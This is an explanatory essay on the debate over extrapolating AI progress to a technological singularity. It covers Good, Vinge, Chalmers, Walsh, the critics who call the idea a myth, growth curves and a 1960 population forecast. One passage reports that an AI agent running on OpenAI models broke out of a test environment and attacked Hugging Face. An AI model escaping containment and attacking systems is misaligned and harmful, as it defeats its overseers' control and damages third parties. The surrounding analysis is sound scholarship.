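# The dispute over extrapolating AI progress to a technological singularity

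## What a singularity forecast claims and what critics object to

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence drives technological progress too fast for people to predict or control. Most accounts of how the world might reach it involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop better AI. Each round of improvement may come sooner than the last, but the term applies whether or not the process speeds up without limit. If the process makes machine intelligence rise rapidly, it is called an intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. The expected result is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

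Talk of a singularity used to come mainly from futurists and novelists. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun. He published the speech in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects similar statements from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe.

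Critics of the singularity forecast can accept that AI works, because the dispute is over what follows from its successes. As of December 2026, AI systems write software better than the vast majority of engineers, by Clark's account, and have found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used programs. A mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

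### One word, several meanings

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without bound or stops having a value, as 1/x does at zero. Few forecasters use the word in this literal sense. The AI researcher Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth, which remains finite at every date.

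"Singularity" can also mean a loss of predictability. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) traces the metaphor to black holes. Nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon, the boundary from which no light escapes, and by analogy nobody living before superintelligence can foresee what comes after it. The science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, who popularised the term in 1993, wrote of a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

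Clark quoted Vinge to the IMF but predicted something milder, a fast but finite change in which science as a whole speeds up and people struggle to keep pace. In Altman's still milder version, the transformation begins while people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts this with the view of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break in which machines overtake humanity.

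Other variants exist. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories. Eden separates the rise of superintelligent machines from a future in which people merge with technology and become superintelligent, but finds that the careful accounts share superintelligence, acceleration in some quantity, and a discontinuity in human history.

The meaning of "singularity" a forecaster chooses determines what evidence would count. Someone who holds that all models fail after superintelligence cannot also extend a curve of economic output ten years past it. Fast but finite change is the easiest version to establish, but also the easiest to announce too early. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that believers in a gradual singularity could treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. In the same article, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research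 Group, proposes a stricter test, which requires the AI to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Jackson had in mind an agent running on OpenAI's models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent failed his test because it was still pursuing a task people had given it and OpenAI could shut it down.

### Four shapes of growth

Most singularity forecasts involve trend extrapolation, which extends a measured curve beyond the data. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year. Under linear growth it gains 1 every year, while under exponential growth it doubles every year. Under hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks, and in this example each doubling takes four-fifths as long as the one before. An S-curve, also called logistic growth, looks exponential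 at first and then levels off at a ceiling, which is 100 in this example.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 17 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 148 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | infinite | 24 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | no value | 91 |
| Formula for year *t* | 1 + *t* | 2^*t* | (5 / (5 − *t*))^3.106 | 100 / (1 + 99 / 2^*t*) |

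The hyperbolic column goes to infinity because its doubling times (1 year, then 0.8, then 0.64 and so on) add up to exactly 5 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic fit is best read as a sign that growth must depart from the pattern before the predicted date.

The exponential and the S-curve are harder to tell apart in practice. In year 3 they are at 8 and 7.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 10 the exponential is eleven times higher. Early data seldom show which of the two a forecaster is looking at, and people have guessed wrong in both directions. Fisher and Severini recall that Theodore Modis, a prolific fitter of S-curves, expected in 2005 that internet use would stabilise at around 72%. They put the current American figure at about 92%, and it is still rising. The blogger Scott Alexander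 (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, adds that official projections showed the growth of solar power levelling off year after year, but it did not. Extrapolation would have failed in another of Alexander's examples, the air-speed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

### Three claims, and what it means to doubt them

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the forecast now common among AI researchers and their circle into three claims:

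- Within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, and the resulting feedback will dramatically speed up AI progress.
- This process will quickly produce superintelligence.
- Superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, and any of them could fail. AI might do nearly all the work of AI research and still not speed it up much, if a shortage of computer chips delays every experiment. A slow or scarce input that limits a whole process, however fast the rest becomes, is called a bottleneck. Or a laboratory might build a superintelligence, but hospitals, courts and building sites might still change at the pace of the people who run them. If a forecaster gives each of the three claims a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it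 hold, the full forecast has only a 34% chance.

Williams notes that each claim also has two parts, the direction of change and its speed and scale. Critics who dispute the direction say that AI will not take over AI research, will not surpass people across the board, or will not change society much. Those who make the more modest objection, to speed and scale, can accept that AI will improve AI but expect the improvement to be slower, the resulting systems to be more uneven and the social change to be more gradual.

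Williams leans towards this modest scepticism, on the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The forecast predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. But Williams also judges that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the predicted speed and scale, that none of them is decisive even on those points, and that the forecast would matter a great deal even if it were right only about the direction of change.

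Some critics go further than predicting delay. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI at all. Because this denies that the companies now in the lead are heading toward superintelligence, it needs more support than a claim that they will take longer to reach it.

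### The myth objection

Many critics begin with the people who believe the forecast. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the dangers of human-level AI to attending a church service for someone else's faith. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes inevitable superintelligence as a narrative that technology "prophets" push. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, similarly calls the idea that AI will destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) blames fiction for much of what people expect of AI.

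The objection has two premises. The first is that religion, science fiction, faith in technology and perhaps commercial interest would lead many people to expect a singularity whether or not one was coming. The second is that people's belief in something is no evidence for it if they would believe it either way. It follows that the number and eminence of the believers should not persuade anyone.

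The second premise is hard to fault, and forecasters do make the appeal to belief that the argument criticizes. Williams takes the forecast seriously partly because very smart, well-informed people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book on superintelligence relied on surveys of experts for its dates. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that people who consider human-level AI a serious prospect were probably more likely to answer. Such a survey may measure how widely an idea has spread among people already drawn to it.

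The objection cannot show that the forecast is false. An expectation can start in a novel and still come true, and a measured rise in what AI can do does not depend on why people hope or fear that it will continue. The charge of faith also fits some forecasters better than others. Fisher and Severini use the phrase "a sort of faith in technology" only when discussing how much a believer must assume, especially one who treats the transformation as certain. Bostrom, who calls it likely, has to assume less. Fisher and Severini also find subjective beliefs about technology and history among the sceptics.

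### The hasty-induction objection

A critic can instead accept the successes but deny that they support the conclusion. One premise of this objection is that the successes are a selected sample. Companies announce the problems their models solved, and the models do best where someone can check the answer easily, as with a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. Fisher and Severini describe economists who separate such "easy" tasks from "hard" ones like management and design, where outcomes are difficult to measure and gains may come much more slowly.

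The other premise is that no known mechanism leads from success at many separate tasks to general intelligence, let alone to runaway growth. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued this for years. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes Pinker's view that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* treats more computing power as necessary for modern AI but apparently not sufficient for a singularity.

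The conference talk *Superintelligence* (2016) offers a comparison that helps show what a mechanism would look like. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. They could calculate an answer, with a margin of safety, because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has equally good equations for self-sustaining growth in intelligence.

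Forecasters respond that AI progress is general. Clark told the IMF that recent advances in mathematics, biology and robotics all relate to the same underlying technology, and in most cases to the same model. Alexander adds that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. If so, many of these successes share one cause, which weakens the second premise where it concerns general ability. It gives much less support to the idea of an intelligence explosion, since a model could get better at everything and still not shorten the time needed to build its successor.

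### When a trend is evidence

The general reply to both objections is that a measured trend with a known cause is evidence, and that refusing to extend it is also a forecast. Anyone who says AI will stay below some level is predicting that the curve will bend, and Alexander asks where and why. He argues that critics should either present their own model of AI progress, with figures for data centre growth and algorithmic improvement, or fall back on what he calls Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process nobody understands will probably last about as long again as it already has.

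If a trend has run for *a* years, the rule gives it a probability of *a* / (*a* + *s*) of lasting at least another *s* years. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so *a* is 7. The rule therefore gives the trend a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting at least two more years and a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more.

The rule is a useful check on anyone who announces that progress is about to stop, but it is weak support for a singularity. It gives the trend an even chance of ending within seven years and does not predict how far AI will have come by then. Alexander also admits not knowing what the assumed probability distribution means for AI. The claim that refusing to extrapolate is a forecast applies fairly to people who plan as though nothing will change. It is less fair to the philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Fisher and Severini place among those who give long-range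 predictions of technology little weight in either direction. Such a sceptic makes no forecast, but also cannot assure anyone that a singularity will not happen.

The value of an extrapolation depends on what the forecaster measured, why it grew and what could stop it. Test scores, chip speed and economic output are different things, and none of them is intelligence itself. Knowing why something grows helps a forecaster predict when it will slow. For example, predicting the slowdown of an epidemic from case counts alone is guesswork, but a rough estimate is possible for someone who knows how fast the disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people remain susceptible. Fisher and Severini describe a race between bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them. If bottlenecks multiply faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress stays roughly steady. The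 world moves towards a singularity only if innovations pull ahead, each making the next one easier.

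## Good's and Vinge's argument, and the charge that the singularity is a myth

Most singularity forecasts go back to one paragraph by I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, was mainly interested in how groups of neurons might produce thought, since he expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". That guess has aged well, because today's AI models are artificial neural networks. His argument for an intelligence explosion is much shorter:

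1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Later writers often quote that line without his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

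Step 3 is true by definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything intellectual also beats everyone at designing machines. Step 4 needs a further assumption, because a machine that can build a slightly better machine starts an explosion only if its successor can make a comparable improvement, and so on for many generations. Good gives no reason to expect that in his paragraph. He also leaves open there whether anyone will build the first machine. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would do so before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

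### Vinge's thirty years

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) adopted Good's argument but changed the date. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising something similar for thirty years, Vinge gave calendar dates so that his deadline would not keep moving. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

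He based this largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. But that trend could give a date for machine intelligence only if the forecaster knew how much computing power a mind needs, and in 1993 nobody did. Vinge describes a workshop of the previous year at which most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, hardware would match the brain around 2012 on the first minority's view and around 2058 on the second's. Vinge also expected the software to take "lots of false starts", and so to arrive only after the hardware had overtaken the brain.

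Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was capable but not superhumanly intelligent, so his headline forecast failed. His wider window runs until the end of 2030, and AI has come much closer to what he had in mind. The best systems now surpass nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work, including programming by Jack Clark's account, though not at every kind.

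Vinge also wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The singularity did not arrive by the date he gave, but hardware did not level off on his schedule either. In 2016 Toby Walsh wrote in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975.

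### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then needs three premises:

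- **Equivalence:** there will be AI before long.
- **Extension:** if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- **Amplification:** if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, deliberate prevention and lack of interest. His claim was far more cautious than Vinge's. He gave human-level AI a better than even chance by 2100 but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the main bottleneck was software.

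For the equivalence premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Both arguments support the possibility of AI much better than they support any particular date for its arrival.

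The extension premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Much depends on whether the improvement really is easy. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain copying is not obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Chalmers expects programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people usually find ways to improve a program or a learning algorithm once they have it.

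Chalmers supplies an assumption missing from Good's fourth step, amplification. His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is over 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also gives an example of diminishing returns, in which the gains halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Even in an endless series, those machines would never get more than about 21% above the starting point in intelligence. Good's third step is true of both series, since each consists of machines that build better machines. The philosopher David Thorstad later disputed the case for runaway growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

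Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be amplified. Chalmers gives a version of the argument that does not depend on its being one. It requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. This version fits the AI of 2026 better than the original does, because researchers can measure how well a model programs without settling whether it is intelligent. Proponents must still show that better programming leads to proportionately better AI programmers, and that other abilities rise with it. Chalmers thinks scientific ability might well do so, but is less hopeful about happiness.

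Writing for the technology-ethics institute IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers, in a talk presenting the argument, never defined his terms or gave reasons for his premises. The published paper does both. A journal later printed 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four that described a singularity as likely and about seven that rejected the idea wholeheartedly. Only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail.

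### The case for calling it a myth

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a respectable reason for not engaging with the premises in his talk *Superintelligence*. The talk lists six premises behind the fear of runaway AI and concedes that several are easy to accept. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily (2023) quotes, he says many believers are "freakishly smart" and can out-argue almost anyone. A listener can therefore judge a strange argument from the inside, by checking its steps, or from the outside, by considering who is making it and what else they want. For example, if visitors in robes came to the door to announce that a UFO had landed, most people would judge the claim by the visitors' appearance.

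Cegłowski argues that belief in the singularity looks like a religion from the outside. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quotes his phrases "Religion 2.0" and "nerd Apocalypse" for a faith that promises immortality and a God its followers build themselves. He also compares AI risk to string theory, because programmers enjoy thinking about it but cannot test it by experiment.

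In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) extends the charge to science fiction and the AI industry. Grba argues that engineers take ambitions from novels, and that readers can come to think an idea is sound because they grew up with it. Companies benefit as well. When the leading laboratories warn that human-level AI could be catastrophic, they often add that only firms with strong internal controls, among which they count themselves, should be licensed to build it. Grba says one can usually replace "superintelligence" in such stories with "magic", "miracle" or "deity" without changing the meaning.

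That last test works on some of the fiction. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* points out that science-fiction writers tend to skip the moment when the machine becomes intelligent. In Vinge's own novella *True Names*, a forgotten government security program grows into a mind over several years, and the story spends a few paragraphs on how. In the *Terminator* films, the military system Skynet simply "got smart". A miracle would serve these plots equally well, but it would not serve in Chalmers's premises, which define each level of intelligence by comparison with human beings and specify what has to produce the next. Fiction also usually leaves out Good's idea that machines could design ever smarter machines. Chalmers found very few stories about this, the closest being John Campbell's "The Last Evolution" of 1932. Science fiction may explain why people find superintelligence easy to imagine,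 but it does not explain well where the argument for an intelligence explosion came from.

Much of Grba's paper concerns the people involved, including a racist email that Nick Bostrom wrote in 1996 and the fraud conviction of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Their conduct has no bearing on whether machines will improve themselves, though it may be a reason to keep such people away from public policy.

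The historical criticism in *Making AI Inevitable* is more precise because Fisher and Severini aim it at forecasters' certainty. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal output into a law of acceleration. He later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In a 1983 article, Vinge was more certain that a singularity would come than about how it would happen, and called the process "not important". Ten years later he added a social mechanism, arguing that competition would drive governments and companies to build superhuman machines whatever the danger. Ray Kurzweil went on to treat the singularity as the destiny of the universe. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoids such language, but Fisher and Severini think he reintroduces the idea of destiny by writing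 about technology as though it had a fate of its own.

The comparison with prophecy is fair when someone is sure of an outcome but indifferent to the process that would produce it, because they have no way of noticing that the process has stopped. It does not fit Chalmers, who names in advance the "defeaters" that could prevent a singularity.

Fisher and Severini also argue that belief can affect the outcome. If human-level AI does become inevitable, they write, a large part of the reason will be that enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Investors' belief is little evidence that superintelligence is possible, but it funds data centres, and that makes what the myth predicts more likely, at least if it is physically possible.

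The religious parallels go deeper than Cegłowski's jokes suggest. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan traces a belief that history is the perfecting of mind, and that completing this process will leave humanity behind. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that technological civilisation was building a planetary brain whose arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Moynihan draws an older and closer parallel between present fears of unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, and late medieval worries about an all-powerful God. Theologians of that period distinguished how God had chosen to act from the far wider range of ways God could act. Researchers now draw a similar line between a superintelligence that respects human interests and one that need not.

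### What the origin of a belief can show

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. Moynihan discusses a famous example, in which the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress was illegitimate because it was a secular version of the Christian hope for the end of days. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea of progress had its own source in people's accumulating discoveries. Religion had taught people to expect an answer to the question of where history was going, he argued, and when the religious answer failed to arrive, they stretched the idea of progress to provide one.

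Moynihan suspects something similar in the debate about AI. He thinks the risks can be real even if people exaggerate them, or the promised paradise, to fill a gap left by religion. He also notes that climate scientists' opponents call them fanatics. A critic who rejects claims about AI because they resemble religion will have trouble objecting when others reject climate science for the same reason.

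The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, made the same point in a reply to Cegłowski. It argued that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that people have to look at the results to tell them apart. Many people before the Wright brothers also wrongly believed they could fly. Anyone who bet against the Wrights because of those failures would have lost, but someone who understood the engineering had a chance of betting correctly.

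Even so, the origin of a belief can change how much weight its popularity deserves. Suppose 60% of the staff at AI companies would believe a singularity was coming if one were, and 50% would believe it even if one were not, because of the novels they read and the shares they own. Learning that one of them believes it then multiplies the odds of a singularity by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises a 5% probability to about 6%. A thousand believers do not multiply the odds by 1.2 a thousand times, because many of them read the same novels and own similar shares.

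Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, recalls the domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars predicted in his childhood, none of which arrived. MIRI cites the Wright brothers. Both sides have picked memorable cases, which don't show how often bold technological forecasts come true.

The record of AI predictions can also justify a low starting probability. Two leaders of the field made forecasts that failed. In 1965 the computer scientist Herbert Simon expected machines to do any work a man could do within twenty years, and in 1970 his colleague Marvin Minsky expected human-level AI in three to eight years. MIRI accepts that people should lower their estimate when an idea looks cranky, but argues that appearances stop mattering much once they have heard the arguments. That is right for listeners who can tell a good argument from a bad one, but Cegłowski was worried about those who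 can't, and most people can't when they hear a technical case for an intelligence explosion. The less people can check an argument for themselves, the more weight they should give to how the idea looks.

### Extraordinary claims

Bayes' rule gives an exact form to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The odds on a claim after seeing some evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A person who gives the singularity a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence about 1,000 times likelier if the forecast is true than if it is false to reach even odds. A person who starts at 1 in 10 needs evidence only nine times likelier. Two people can therefore accept the maxim and still disagree about whether today's evidence is enough.

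The starting point depends a good deal on the claim. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* describes the singularity as a rare bold idea that came to look more probable on examination, and gives human-level AI a chance of perhaps 75% within about 300 years if no great disaster intervenes. Spread evenly, that is only 2.5% per decade. So someone can think human-level AI is very likely eventually and still demand a lot of evidence that it will arrive in the next few years. The maxim applies most strongly to forecasts of very fast change in the near future.

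The reply that scepticism is itself a forecast applies to fewer sceptics than forecasters suppose. The claim that there will be no singularity is compatible with many futures, including steady progress, stagnation, war and a slow transformation over two centuries, so it can be probable without a detailed argument for any one of them. The reply does apply to sceptics who expect nothing much to change, because they are predicting a single, strange future. As MIRI points out, anyone writing at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have had to make some extreme-sounding predictions to be accurate. Even 2% annual growth would make the economy about seven times as large in a century.

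### Walsh's objections to the argument itself

Walsh disputes the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence and does not discuss the people who believe in it. He does not doubt that superhuman machines are coming, and in 2016 he expected them within 30 or 40 years.

One target is the speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading voice on the dangers of AI, gave a short version in 1996. If computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and the workers are computer programs that speed up with it, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The intervals add up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2021 but later abandoned both the estimate and the argument from hardware.

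Walsh replies that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Vinge had already used the example of a dog, asking whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight, and had distinguished minds that are merely fast from minds that are better. Good had seen the problem too. In a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth, he allows that computers might run a million times faster than the brain, but still thinks an ultraintelligent machine would have to do many things in parallel. Walsh's objection therefore counts against Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, which relied on speed alone, but not against Good's, which depends on machines that design better machines. The comparison also favors Walsh because a dog cannot do AI research at any speed, while a program as capable as a good human researcher could. If such a program did a year's thinking in a week,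 it would be useful even if it never became more intelligent.

Walsh also objects that human intelligence is not a special threshold. It is part of a spectrum running from cockroach through mouse to human, and forecasters rarely specify whether a machine must surpass the average person or the cleverest one before the intelligence explosion begins. He argues that, after Copernicus and Darwin, people should distrust any theory that puts them at a turning point.

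One reply is that the human level matters only because humans currently design AI, so a machine that matches them at that particular job can take over the work. Chalmers allows that the process could start with a system well below human intelligence overall, provided that it could improve itself. Walsh anticipated part of this reply and called it circular, because it assumes that people are clever enough to build a machine that is clever enough to carry on without them. He is right that this assumption needs separate evidence, which people can look for by trying to build such a machine.

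Walsh puts more weight on the difference between doing a task well and getting better at learning. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but speech recognition systems did nothing to improve deep learning, which researchers improved slowly. He uses this distinction to challenge Chalmers's extension premise, asking why anyone should expect a better learning algorithm soon after the first human-level AI. Cegłowski made a similar point about brain surgeons, who cannot operate on the part of themselves that is good at surgery. MIRI answered that software differs from surgeons because a program that finds a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart.

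Both sides had a point in 2016, when no AI system could do much useful programming. The objection has since lost some of its force, because programming, unlike speech recognition, is part of designing a learning algorithm, and AI now programs very well. Two doubts remain that skill at programming does not settle. One is Walsh's point about diminishing returns. If a system's first improvement adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the last, it can improve itself for ever without exceeding twice its original intelligence. The other is that the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better, an effect that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake.

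### The exchange of autumn 2026

In a recent video from the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi says there is no basis for the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030. She argues that the claim depends on recursive self-improvement, and that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build a machine smarter than us. If anyone knew, she says, they would have built one already. She concludes that there is no rational basis for concern.

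Her institute colleague Olle Häggström thinks the argument proves too much. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) observes that the argument's only fact about AI is that the smarter machine does not exist yet. The same is true of every future invention, so by this reasoning nobody should ever worry about one. It would also mean that economists could not forecast growth, since they expect much of it to come from technology that nobody has developed.

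Häggström's main example is nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to warn him of nuclear weapons. Nobody had built one yet, so by Hattiangadi's standard, Roosevelt should have ignored the warning.

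The letter is a weaker example than Rutherford's lecture, because by then physicists had discovered fission and understood in outline how a bomb might work. But even that is less knowledge than Hattiangadi demands. Her demand also does not fit well with how people build AI. Engineers train a neural network by setting up a process that finds the operations it will perform. They do not specify those operations themselves, and often cannot explain the result afterwards. Chalmers had met a similar objection from the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who held that designing a superhuman mind would require complete knowledge of our own. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce such a mind in a quite different way. Evolution produced human intelligence without anyone specifying the operations.

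A narrower version of Hattiangadi's complaint still holds. She was discussing forecasts for 2030, and ignorance of how something will work is a good reason to distrust a precise date for it. Szilard's idea was sound, but in 1933 he did not know which element would sustain the reaction. Someone who believed him that autumn would have been right about the bomb but would have had very little basis for predicting that it was twelve years away. Häggström does not claim to have shown that superintelligence is close, and he refers readers to technical studies of self-improvement for that question.

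## A 1960 population forecast and the long curve of economic growth

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), three researchers at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that if population kept growing as it had over that period, it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had both a mechanism and a date for this singularity, whereas Szilard in 1933 had a mechanism for the atomic bomb but no way to predict when one would be built.

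The curve is a hyperbola. For a population *N* in year *t*, it is

*N* = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 34 years, and the two after that about 17 and eight and a half. The curve typically missed the 24 estimates by about 7%, a good fit given how rough ancient population figures are.

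The choice of 13 November was a joke about von Foerster's birthday, although 2026.87 does fall in mid-November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen tells Gibbs (2026) that the 1960 paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

The paper defended the approximate date with more confidence. It calculated that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, while its own forecast extended the data by only 4%. That figure is correct in years but much less reassuring in doublings, because world population had doubled about four times between the year 1 and 1958, and the curve fitted infinitely many doublings into the remaining 69 years.

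| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | about 8% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | about 12% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | about 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | about 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 times the actual figure |

The forecast was fairly accurate for forty years. Willms observes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the actual population was still higher than forecast. The predicted population overtook the actual one at about that time and then grew much faster.

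The growth rate diverged from the forecast much earlier than total population did. On the curve, annual growth should have risen from 1.6% in the 1960s to 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. Instead, it fell from 2.0% to 1.9% and then 1.8%, based on figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993). Because the population had started the period above the curve, anyone who checked the forecast only against total population would have noticed the problem about 25 years late.

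### More people, more ideas

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve and level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate. A large human population can cooperate against nature instead of competing for what nature provides, so its growth rate might rise with its size.

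The economist Michael Kremer later formalized this idea in a model where more people produce more ideas, more ideas lead to more food, and more food supports more people. In the simplest version, output depends on technology, population and a fixed amount of land. Output is *A* × *p*^α, where *A* is the level of technology, *p* is the population, and α is less than 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before.

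Kremer then assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population grows when income per head is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology therefore leads to a larger population at the old standard of living. The size of the increase depends on land's share of output, 1 − α. If that share is one-third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people.

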